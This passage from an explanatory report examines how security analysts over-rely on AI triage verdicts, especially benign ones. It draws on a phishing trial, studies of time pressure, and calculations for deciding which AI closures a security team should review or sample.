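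| Share of missed attacks that the AI also missed | 19% | 49% |

Analysts' average accuracy rose from 68% to 83% when they saw the AI's verdict, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. They missed as many attacks as before, but about half of those were now ones the AI had also missed. A second reviewer is useful mainly for catching what the first one missed, and the share of analysts who caught what the AI had missed fell from 83% to 54% when they saw its verdict.

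The benign label made analysts 21 percentage points more likely to call a harmless email harmless, and 29 points more likely to say the same of a malicious one. The label made them readier to say "harmless" whether or not it was true. If the AI had helped them tell the two apart, the second figure should have been close to zero. Average accuracy rose because most emails in the queue were harmless.

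Some of this was a reasonable response to what Bono had told the analysts. Under the points scheme, calling an email malicious was the better choice whenever the chance that it was malicious exceeded one in five. Bono had told them that the chance was only one in twenty for an email the AI had called benign. To call such an email malicious, they needed to find evidence about five times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one.

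Errors have different consequences in a SOC. If a missed attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, escalating is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about one in a hundred. A benign verdict that is 95% reliable leaves a 5% chance of an attack, so it would not be enough to close an alert. The 95% figure also sounds more reassuring than it should, because it doesn't show what share of attacks the AI misses. In each queue, the AI was right on 19 of its 20 benign verdicts but missed one of the five attacks.

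Other studies also report overall gains that hide losses. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked legal paperwork with an AI's recommendations. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results on questions where the AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people who saw the AI's answers directly adopted wrong ones more often than not.

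### What the 6.5-fold gain means

Bono reports that analysts with the AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the AI makes no mistakes and that nobody reads the emails it calls benign. With the planted error rate and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1 times. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in both cases to leaving the emails marked benign unread.

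In the experiment, the analysts read every email. Those with AI verdicts took 50.5 minutes on average and those without took 56.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups found about the same number of attacks, so the analysts with AI verdicts found roughly 1.1 times as many per minute. For a SOC whose analysts still check every email, the main benefit in this trial was fewer false alarms.

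### Whether analysts rubber-stamped the verdicts

Bono states in the abstract that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. The claim in the discussion section covers verdicts in general, although Bono also acknowledges there that analysts were less diligent about emails the AI had called benign.

For malicious verdicts, the claim is reasonable. Analysts who saw those verdicts were only slightly more likely to agree with them than analysts who judged the same emails unaided, whether the AI was right or wrong. They also spent 53% longer on malicious emails, at 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but they add up to the reported totals only as minutes.)

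The extra time is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the malicious emails were at the front of this group's queue, when the analysts were still getting used to the task. The group that saw the emails in the same order without verdicts could show whether position alone slowed people down, but Bono doesn't report that group's times per email.

The claim fails for benign verdicts. Analysts became much more likely to agree with them, and the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong. Still, 54% of analysts caught the planted attack, so most were not approving benign verdicts automatically.

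### How far the result applies elsewhere

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The finding about missed attacks is more credible because it does not obviously help sell the agent, but Bono uses it to argue that analysts do not need to review benign verdicts at all.

The planted errors differ from real ones in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The AI had originally judged these emails correctly, so they were probably easier than the attacks it really misses. Analysts without AI might also miss more of those harder attacks, which would narrow the gap between the groups. But the planted explanations were borrowed from other emails. When an AI really misreads an email, its explanation will fit that email's details, which could make it more persuasive.

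The verdict may not have caused the whole effect either. The planted attack always came after the emails labelled malicious, in a long run of mostly harmless ones, where attention may have drifted. Results from the group that had the AI's order but no verdicts could again settle this, but Bono reports them only for the productivity calculation, not for the planted errors.

The trial also covered only emails, with all the evidence for each one in a single folder. Microsoft has since begun extending the same agent to some identity and cloud alerts. Analysts checking those alerts may have to search other systems for evidence against the agent's verdict, which would make a wrong benign verdict harder to catch.

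Medical studies suggest that the difference between benign and malicious verdicts isn't universal. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists checking chest X-rays for lung cancer missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI, but 20.7–33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. False alarms swayed them at least as much, raising their false-positive rate from 51.4% to 80.5–86.0%.

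People also defer to other people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. The odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. A SOC that moves the first look from a junior analyst to an AI therefore won't necessarily see more deference. Bono had no group that reviewed a colleague's verdicts for comparison.

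Benign verdicts deserve more doubt than malicious ones because a SOC seldom looks again at an alert it has closed. This is true even if people don't always defer more to benign verdicts.

### Trials that did not test wrong verdicts

The other well-known trials of AI in security work report large gains, but none of them reports what happened when the AI was wrong.

The most recent is *Beyond the Hype* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience in security operations to use either standard tools or an AI platform from Dropzone AI. Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to cloud storage and the other about failed logins. According to the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), AI users correctly judged whether the first alert needed further action 97% of the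 time, compared with 68% for those using standard tools. On the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The advertised "22–29% more accurate" therefore refers to percentage points.

The AI users were also 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* reports that the first alert took 58 minutes with AI and 105 without, and the second took 30 with AI and 78 without. Dropzone says it commissioned the study, while the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states that the company had no influence on the content.

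The Cloud Security Alliance report covered escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to a passage reproduced in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). A real attack that the AI had closed as benign would never reach that stage. On the second alert, 15% of AI users still reached the wrong conclusion, but the published results don't separate people the AI misled from people who misread good information.

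The participants' confidence seems to have been a poor guide to whether they were right. Both groups rated theirs between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4, even though the manual group was wrong about a third of the time. Virtualization Review treats the ratings as a sign that participants didn't over-rely on the AI, which seems a less natural reading.

Microsoft's older trials of its Security Copilot assistant have the same gap. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 147 professionals and 149 novices on two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one with fraudulent emails. With Copilot, professionals were 7% more accurate and about 23% faster at a given level of accuracy. Novices were 35% more accurate and about 26% faster.

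Professionals with Copilot also included 49% more of the key facts in their incident summaries. But another AI graded those summaries, and the researchers hadn't asked it to look for unsupported claims. A summary with seven true facts and two invented ones would have scored the same on content as one with only the seven true facts.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) found that Copilot made administrators 34.5% more accurate and 29.8% faster at tasks such as diagnosing failed logins. Bono and Xu didn't plant any AI errors either, and their AI grader scored written answers by the key facts they included. These trials are reasonable evidence that AI helps people on average, but a SOC can't use them to estimate how many of the attacks the AI missed would be caught by its analysts.

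Vendors also present agreement between the AI and analysts as proof of accuracy. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026) bases its figure on customer trials with 138,475 alerts. If analysts can see the AI's verdict before giving their own, some of that agreement may be deference. In Bono's trial, analysts without AI reached the same answer as the AI on about 65% of emails, while those who saw its verdicts agreed with it on 83%. The AI was equally accurate for both groups.

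### Testing a benign verdict

Bono didn't test any way to reduce the misses, so the advice here is inferred from how they happened.

The two sample explanations in Bono's appendix suggest where to start. In one, the AI classifies an email as malicious because it imitates a DocuSign notification and links to an unrelated domain, which an analyst can check quickly. In the other, the AI classifies an email as benign because it found no evidence of phishing and the branding and unsubscribe options fit a professional newsletter. The explanation lists the new sender and the domain's unknown reputation but discounts both.

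The second explanation would fit a careful attacker's fake newsletter equally well. Bono planted the missed attacks by attaching a harmless email's explanation to a malicious one. An analyst can ask whether the AI's explanation would still make sense if the email were an attack. If it would, the explanation is not a reason to close the case.

The analyst should next look for evidence against the verdict. Suppose the AI labels a supplier's invoice benign because the sender is known, the wording is normal and the attachment contains no malware. All of that would also be true if a criminal had broken into the supplier's mailbox. The fraud would show in the bank details, so the analyst should compare the account number with the one on the last invoice the company paid and, if it has changed, phone the supplier on a number already on file. Checking the sender's address again would not help, because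 it would be genuine in either case.

Malicious verdicts need checking too, though the error is often easier to see. In one ticket at the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that the agent had reported password-stealing malware on a computer. The alert mentioned the malware only in its background references, as an example of what the detection rule was meant to catch. The agent also wrote in its draft that it had found no matching activity on the machine, so an analyst looking for evidence against the verdict would have found it in the same report.

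Before closing an alert, the analyst should write down their own reason, naming at least one fact they checked and where they found it. If they can't, they haven't yet checked the verdict. "Account number matches the May invoice in the payments system" is enough, but "Consistent with routine billing" is not, because it only repeats the AI's impression.

This also makes the closing report more useful to colleagues. At the university, the wording of the typical closing report was 96.7% similar to the agent's draft. On 26 of the 108 tickets, analysts deleted the uncertainty the agent had expressed. They often had a good reason. Fifteen of the uncertain alerts they closed as benign concerned the same kind of network tunnel, which students commonly set up on their own devices. A note giving that reason would let a colleague tell local knowledge from a guess.

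The SOC should ask analysts for a reason both when they agree with the AI and when they disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If analysts can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree, the SOC is making over-reliance more likely.

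A team can look for signs of over-reliance by counting separately how often analysts overturn malicious and benign verdicts. A single combined rate can look normal even if analysts never question a benign verdict. The university's analysts changed none of the agent's 38 benign verdicts, but that alone proves little. Even if only 95% of the AI's benign verdicts were correct, there would be about a one in seven chance that all 38 were. At that accuracy, a team should expect about ten errors in 200 benign verdicts, and the chance of there being none would be less than one in 10,000. If analysts have overturned none of 200, either the AI is much more accurate than 95% or they are missing its mistakes.

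## Deciding when there is little time

An analyst on a busy shift can't do every check described so far. Other alerts are waiting in the queue, and the attacker may be moving faster than the analyst. There are also response-time targets, which many SOCs set for themselves and outside monitoring firms often write into their contracts. If an alert counts as handled once someone closes it, accepting the AI's benign verdict is the quickest way to meet the target.

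### Attackers who leave less time

In July 2026 Matt Bromiley, an incident responder who also teaches at the SANS Institute, described a very fast intrusion in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*. The attacker got in through a malicious software package. Within minutes they had gone from exploring the network to spreading to other machines, running one script after another. Bromiley said that this stage is usually slow and manual, and that teams set their on-call rotas and detection thresholds on that assumption.

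An attacker this quick could reach other machines well within 45 minutes, the median length of an investigation in Prophet Security's survey. The scripts had clear comments and changed quickly, so Bromiley suspects that AI wrote them, but the team found no proof.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on attackers' use, since September, of autonomous tools built to test an organisation's defences. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the weaknesses were not new and that the main change was speed. Weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes.

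These tools also make attacks easier to repeat, so they can add alerts to the queue as well as shorten the time for each one. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists measures that give defenders some time back. For example, a team can plant a fake password where no legitimate user would look, so that anyone who tries it sets off an early warning and wastes some time.

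There is still little evidence on attackers' speed. Bromiley described one case, and the NCSC's warning is mostly about how fast attackers find a way in, not how fast they spread afterwards. Neither gives a typical time that a SOC could plan around.

### Matching faces in two seconds

Analysts with less time might check the AI's answer less and accept more of its mistakes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this idea on 129 members of the public, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer.

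For each viewing time, the system was right on 24 pairs and wrong on two. The researchers told participants that it was right 92.3% of the time.

| Viewing time | Correct before seeing the system's answer | Correct afterwards | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

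The figures for first answers follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. The system helped at every speed, and significantly more at two seconds than at ten. People using it still did worse than the system would have done alone.

When the system was wrong, many people gave up a correct answer. The last column suggests they did this more often when they had less time to look, but differences this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

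The title's claim about reliance comes from other results, including how often people changed their answers, which was on 17.7% of pairs when they had two seconds and 14.8% when they had ten. But people with less time made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more reason to switch. Confidence seems to have mattered too. On pairs the system got wrong, people gave up a correct answer 33% of the time when their first answer was a guess, and 6.7% of the time when they had been definite.

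Hua and colleagues had run an earlier version with easier faces. The effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant, despite the large sample. The researchers suspected that people were already too accurate for the system to help much, so they chose harder faces. Their explanation is plausible, but the positive result came only on the second attempt.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

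In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved towards the AI:

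reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the expert's final answer is 40%. The expert has moved 20 points and stopped 20 points short of the AI's estimate, so reliance is 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.5. Reliance would be 0 if the expert stayed at 20% and 1 if the expert adopted the AI's 60%.

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). In the example, that would move the final answer from 39.2% to 41.6%, so the effect is small.

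The measure also ignores direction, so an expert who moved from 20% down to 0%, away from the AI, would still score 0.25. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, will differ somewhat anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show by how much. In a second analysis, which accounted for direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, but the researchers didn't test that difference.

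Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful reversals using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the cut-off followed the AI's advice to the wrong side. The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement must be higher than 7%, because the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right.

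Of the 38 reversals, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without, but the average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The example shows how errors can grow without causing more reversals. If the true figure is 20%, 39.2% and 41.6% are both on the wrong side of the cut-off, but the second is further off. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The number of reversals also matters more to a SOC than their size, since an analyst either closes an alert or doesn't.

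### Earlier experiments

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that time pressure makes people accept wrong advice. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined over-reliance as giving the AI's answer when it wasn't the best one.

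In an experiment with 316 people, some had a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Among people who saw the AI's advice before answering, over-reliance was 41% without the timer and 59% with it (p = 0.008). Among those who answered first and then saw the advice, it was 36% without the timer and 44% with it, which the researchers call a marginal increase.

Some of this rise may not be due to deference. People working without AI also did much worse with the timer, scoring 51% instead of 66%, so rushed people may have made more of the same mistakes as the AI on their own. Average scores hid the problem, as they did in Bono's phishing trial. People who saw the advice first scored 74% with the timer, only slightly less than the 77% without it.

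Another of the team's experiments, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, not a significant difference. People who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, so the untimed periods were a poor comparison. Nobody has tested whether analysts also keep rushing when a shift becomes quiet.

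A study of airport luggage screening had a different result. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, with five or ten seconds for each bag. They uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, which showed how much of it they had searched. For half the bags, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time.

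In a study by Rieger and colleagues, people with less time missed more weapons (by 9.4 percentage points) and raised more false alarms (by 4.0 points). They also searched less of a bag before declaring it safe, but there was no evidence that they depended more on the aid.

Most weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, people found weapons equally well wherever they were, but with five seconds they did 4.8 points worse when the weapon was outside that quarter. An analyst doing triage in a hurry may likewise check only the usual log and miss an attack that left traces in another.

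### Why the results conflict

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) also used luggage images and gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds for each. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical, though they found the opposite themselves.

The accuracy results are more mixed. When the aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, time pressure harmed performance as much as it did without an aid. If people had responded to the pressure by following a highly reliable aid, the aid should have protected their performance. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure did not reduce performance. That could mean that people who had inspected the bag poorly relied more on the aid to make up for it. Rieger and Manzey found no case in which time pressure improved overall performance.

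The results probably conflict partly because the aids differed in how accurate they were compared with the people using them. People matching faces were right 65% of the time on their own, and their aid was right 92% of the time. In the 2021 luggage experiment, people were right 88% of the time on their own and the aid 85%, so ignoring it was sensible. Rieger and colleagues add that earlier studies in which reliance rose used much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to rely on the aid.

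The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Giving them less time to look at the problem didn't consistently raise reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually lowered it. One explanation is that rushed people keep the first answer, whether it is their own or the AI's. That would fit the puzzle and pathology results, though not the luggage experiment where the advice came first. If this explanation is right, showing the AI's verdict at the top of every alert is the riskier order for a SOC during busy periods.

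### What carries over to a SOC

None of these experiments involved security alerts. Participants had seconds, or about a minute, to decide, and all the evidence was on the screen. In a SOC, however, time pressure mostly affects whether the analyst searches for more evidence. Half the bags in the luggage experiment contained a weapon, while real attacks are rare among alerts. Participants also had to give an answer every time, but an analyst can leave a case open.

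Thurner and colleagues list as future work an experiment comparing how senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without AI. It would also vary whether the AI gives reasons, sources or a confidence level. No such experiment appears to have come out by early December 2026. Bono's trial paid security analysts for speed but didn't compare different time limits, and Banstola and colleagues watched analysts at work without changing how much time they had.

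Until someone runs it, a SOC can be fairly confident that rushed analysts will make more mistakes of their own, since most of these experiments found that people did worse with less time. It is uncertain whether they will also accept more of the AI's mistakes. But people often accepted wrong advice even when they had more time, so a SOC shouldn't count on a hurried analyst to catch an attack the AI missed.

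### A ten-minute decision

Suppose an analyst has ten minutes to decide on an alert that a sales manager's account has logged in from a country where it has never been used before. The AI calls the login benign because the manager's calendar shows a trade fair there this week and someone approved the login on the manager's phone. The AI's record shows that it read only the login log and the calendar.

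The AI's reasons are weak because an intruder who has read the calendar could pick the same country, and people sometimes approve a phone prompt they didn't trigger. The analyst should keep the checks that could change what happens in the next hour.

| Minutes | Check | Why it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Read the login record and write down what would justify locking the account | The analyst is less likely to bend later findings to fit the verdict |
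| 1–5 | Look at what the account has done since the login, such as forwarding email, adding a new phone for approvals or downloading many files | This would show harm in progress |
| 5–6 | Search for the same outside address on other accounts | The attack may have spread |
| 6–8 | Phone the manager on the number in the staff directory | The manager knows who logged in, and an intruder may be reading the email |
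| 8–10 | Close the alert, lock the account or leave the case open, and note the reason | The next person needs to know what is still unchecked |

The analyst can postpone checking the address's reputation, reviewing the past month of logins, working out how someone might have stolen the password, and writing a polished report, because these are unlikely to change the first decision.

The analyst can close the alert if the manager confirms logging in at that exact time and the account's activity looks normal. Confirming only that the manager was abroad isn't enough, because an intruder could have logged in during the same trip.

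If the account has started forwarding its email to an outside address, the analyst should lock it at once, even if that is only two minutes in, because an administrator can unlock the account later but can't recall email that an intruder has already copied. The analyst should also end the account's open sessions, since a lock doesn't always remove someone who is already logged in. The remaining checks can follow.

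The decision is hardest when the manager doesn't answer and the account looks normal so far. The analyst then has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary lock against the harm of giving a real intruder more time. If another hour of access for an intruder would do 50 times as much harm as locking the manager out by mistake, locking is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the account runs the company's payments, a mistaken lock might do half as much harm as the intruder, and locking would be worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 3.

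Nobody can estimate all this in ten minutes, so the SOC should work it out beforehand from its own records. If three of the last 1,000 similar alerts were real attacks, the chance that this one is real is about 0.3%, and the analyst should leave the manager's account unlocked and the case open.

An open case needs a note that names its owner, the time of the next check and the trigger for acting sooner, so that someone keeps watching it. Here the analyst might write that they will phone again in 20 minutes, and that anyone who sees a new forwarding rule or a login from a second country should lock the account immediately.

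Locking an account is also only a partial defence, because it doesn't remove malicious software or stop an intruder who controls a second account. In Bromiley's incident the attacker came in through a software package, so locking one employee's account might have achieved little. Bromiley said the team wished they had already limited the access of their service accounts, which are for programs rather than people.

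### The dispute over acting fast

Practitioners disagree about how quickly to act when the AI classifies an alert as malicious. In Thurner and colleagues' interviews, one analyst thought delay was the greater risk and was ready to accept a few wrongly locked accounts. Security chiefs in the same study argued that the number of alerts makes automation essential. Another analyst called automated actions too risky and doubted they were feasible. A SOC manager warned that the AI might disrupt the business by blocking a legitimate partner's web domain or cutting off a critical server.

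The two sides are partly talking about different actions. An administrator can unlock an account in minutes, but restarting a hospital or factory system may take much longer. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout accepts both arguments in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. He says that defenders working at human speed will struggle against automated attacks, but that a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack.

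The NCSC's approach is to estimate how risky each defensive action is and automate the least risky first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The least risky actions often only advise a person. Dave Chismon of the NCSC cautions that proving an action is low-risk needs more research.

Help Net Security reports a 2026 SANS survey of 536 security and IT professionals in which two-thirds said that AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times. The survey can't be used to calculate an error rate because it doesn't show how many AI answers they had used in total, but it is a reason to keep fast actions easy to undo.

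On balance, the case for acting fast is strong when the step is easy to undo and the possible harm is growing quickly, but weak when the step would stop something people depend on. These arguments don't help when the AI has labeled an attack benign, because there is no malicious verdict to act on. Acting fast then means closing the alert, and analysts seldom reopen closed alerts, even though it is easy to do.

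A SOC can check its own records for signs that time pressure is doing harm. For the same type of alert, it can compare how often analysts overturn benign verdicts, and how many searches they run before closing, in the busiest and quietest hours. If both numbers fall when the queue is long, analysts are probably skipping checks. Another warning sign is a burst of closures just before the response deadline. In that case, the SOC should let analysts meet the deadline by leaving a case open with an owner and a time for its next review.

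## Choosing which AI verdicts a person must review

A SOC that can't check every verdict properly should decide beforehand which ones a person will review. Otherwise analysts make that choice during a busy shift, and they are likely to skip the alerts the AI has labeled benign. There are five main options, and a SOC can combine them.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review every verdict | A person has a chance to catch any error | Takes the most time, and hurried reviewers may simply agree |
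| Review only malicious verdicts | Analysts spend their time where attacks are most common | Nobody looks for the attacks the AI missed |
| Review by consequence | Protects the systems where a mistake would do most harm | An attacker can start on a machine that seems unimportant |
| Sample closed alerts at random | Shows how often the AI closes alerts wrongly | Catches few of the missed attacks itself |
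| Judge some cases blind | Reviewers can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen | Takes longer and raises more false alarms |

Reviewing more alerts can cause a team to miss more attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulated a SOC that acts automatically on every alert its tools flag unless an analyst reviews it first. Raising the share of flagged alerts under review from 12% to 100% cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also cut the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection fell because the simulation assumes that analysts recognise only 90% of the real attacks they review. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is real. Someone who reviews only malicious verdicts can cancel a false alarm or wrongly dismiss an attack, but can't find an attack that the AI missed.

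Review by consequence can also miss wrongly closed alerts. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that automated systems close more than half of the cases in the company's monitoring service. He wants people to be able to stop any automated response that could disrupt essential systems. A rule based on disruption would cover harmful actions but let every wrong closure through, because closing an alert disrupts nothing. A SOC should also consider what an attacker could reach if a closure were wrong, such as the payroll, the backups or an administrator's account.

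### The case for leaving benign verdicts unreviewed

Microsoft says its triage agent resolves the alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the malicious ones open for an analyst. The company also says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are harmless, so resolving the false alarms removes most of the queue.

Bono defends leaving benign verdicts unreviewed, using results from the phishing trial. Analysts who can see a benign verdict mostly agree with it, so their review adds little protection, and they could spend those hours on emails that are more likely to be malicious. Bono estimates that a SOC that used an AI with 80% recall and left its benign verdicts unreviewed would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with the 79% that analysts caught without AI. Adjusting for experience narrowed the gap to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant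 (p = 0.497), and Bono concludes that the practice does not reduce protection.

That conclusion is too strong. With so few analysts, the result is also consistent with a true loss of about 15 points. The argument from agreement is also flawed, since analysts agreed so often partly because they had seen the verdict. Those who hadn't seen it caught 83% of the attacks that the AI had called benign. That's a reason to keep the review but hide the verdict from reviewers.

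### What review adds in 1,000 emails

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of the downside of each choice. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 120 of them are malicious, about the same share as in Microsoft's own sample. The AI catches 80% of the malicious emails (its recall), and 80% of its malicious verdicts are right (its precision). Bono says these two rates are close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

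1. The AI catches 80% of the 120 malicious emails, which is 96, and wrongly clears the other 24.
2. Those 96 make up 80% of its malicious verdicts, so it gives 96 ÷ 0.8 = 120 malicious verdicts, and 24 of them are false alarms.
3. The remaining 880 emails get benign verdicts. Of these, 856 are harmless and 24 are malicious.
4. Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, so 24 × 0.46 = 11 attacks get through. Analysts without AI missed 17%, so with blind review 24 × 0.17 = 4 get through.
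5. Analysts spent 1.8 minutes on a harmless email with the verdict visible and 2.4 minutes without it. For 880 emails, that comes to 26 hours and 35 hours.
6. Analysts who saw a correct benign verdict still called the email malicious 14% of the time, which gives 856 × 0.14 = 120 false alarms. Without AI the figure was 35%, which gives 300.

| Review of the 880 benign verdicts | Attacks that get through | Analyst time | False alarms from review |
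|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 hours | 0 |
| Verdict visible | about 11 | about 26 hours | about 120 |
| Blind | about 4 | about 35 hours | about 300 |

The calculation assumes that one person reviews each email, that the SOC acts on that person's answer, and that the errors Bono planted were as hard to spot as real ones. It also assumes that reviewers stay as alert as they did in the trial, where a fifth of the emails were malicious. Only 24 of the 880 emails here are malicious, so reviewers might well miss more of them. Even if these assumptions hold, the trial was small, so the 11 could be anything from 8 to 14 and the 4 from 2 to 7.

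Bono is right that people should review the malicious verdicts first. Checking all 120 would take 5.6 hours and confirm about 84 attacks, or four minutes per attack. Checking the 880 benign verdicts with the AI's answer visible would take about two hours per attack caught, but it would catch 13 of the 24 attacks among them, which is hard to call a minimal benefit.

Whether those 13 are worth the time depends largely on the false alarms. If each false alarm takes another 15 minutes to clear up, visible review takes a little over four hours for each attack caught. Blind review catches seven more attacks, and each additional one takes nearly eight more hours. That is worth it for a message that could divert a supplier's payment, but probably not for a crude scam that the mail filter will block next time. A SOC could therefore use blind review for emails sent to the finance department and rely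 on sampling for most others.

A more accurate AI would change the answer. If its precision and recall were both 95%, only six of the 880 emails it judged benign would be malicious. Visible review would catch about three of them, and each catch would take eight hours of work, not counting time spent on false alarms. The case for skipping review gets stronger as the AI misses fewer malicious emails, but a SOC can rely on that only if it has measured how many its own AI misses.

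Reviewing only the malicious verdicts also lets some attacks through. Analysts in the trial rejected 12% of the correct malicious verdicts, which here would be about 12 emails. Together with the 24 attacks that nobody reviewed, 36 would get through, compared with 24 if the SOC had acted on every AI verdict without review, but false alarms would fall from 24 to 13. An analyst who rejects a malicious verdict closes an alert, so the SOC should check a sample of those closures too.

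### Why the share of correct closures misleads

Whoever decides to let an AI close alerts will probably see what percentage of its closures were correct. That percentage can be high even when the AI misses a large share of attacks. Counts from ALERT-BENCH, the triage test by Tsegai and colleagues, show this. The best of the five original methods, Direct-Prompt, handled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were attacks and 1,022 were harmless.

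It missed 91 attacks and caught 134. The number of false alarms follows from its F1 score of 0.744, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

0.744 = 268 ÷ (268 + 91 + false alarms)

This gives about one false alarm, so Direct-Prompt closed 1,112 alerts, of which 1,021 (92%) were harmless. The other 91 were attacks, so it missed 40% of the 225 attacks.

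The two percentages differ so much because they have different denominators. The closure figure looks better the rarer attacks are. If only one alert in 10,000 were an attack, an AI that missed 40% of attacks would still be right in more than 99.99% of its closures.

A July 2026 opinion piece in The Hacker News argues that AI can resolve 98% of alerts without a person and that its verdicts are 98% accurate. It also estimates that a company with 450,000 alerts a year will have 54 real threats among the alerts that look like noise. An AI that is 98% accurate could make 9,000 mistakes on that many alerts, so it could miss all 54 threats and still be 98% accurate.

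Agreement with human analysts has the same weakness. CrowdStrike (2025) says its triage AI is accurate because it agrees with the company's own experts more than 98% of the time. If those experts had judged 2% of the alerts malicious, a program that closed every alert would have agreed with them 98% of the time. Microsoft's performance page for its agent lists daily activity, average time to triage and computing capacity used, none of which shows how many malicious alerts the agent misses.

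### Sampling closed alerts

To find out how often an AI closes alerts about real attacks, a SOC has to reopen some closed alerts and investigate them properly. If it picks them at random and finds no real attacks, it can use a simple rule to estimate the largest share of closed alerts that could still be real attacks.

Suppose a fraction r of all closures hide an attack. The chance that n randomly chosen closures include none of these is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if all n closures are clean, the true rate is probably below 3/n, in the sense that a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

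A sample of 300 with no attacks therefore supports a rate below 1 in 100, and a SOC needs about 3,000 to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. If one of the 3,000 is an attack, the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

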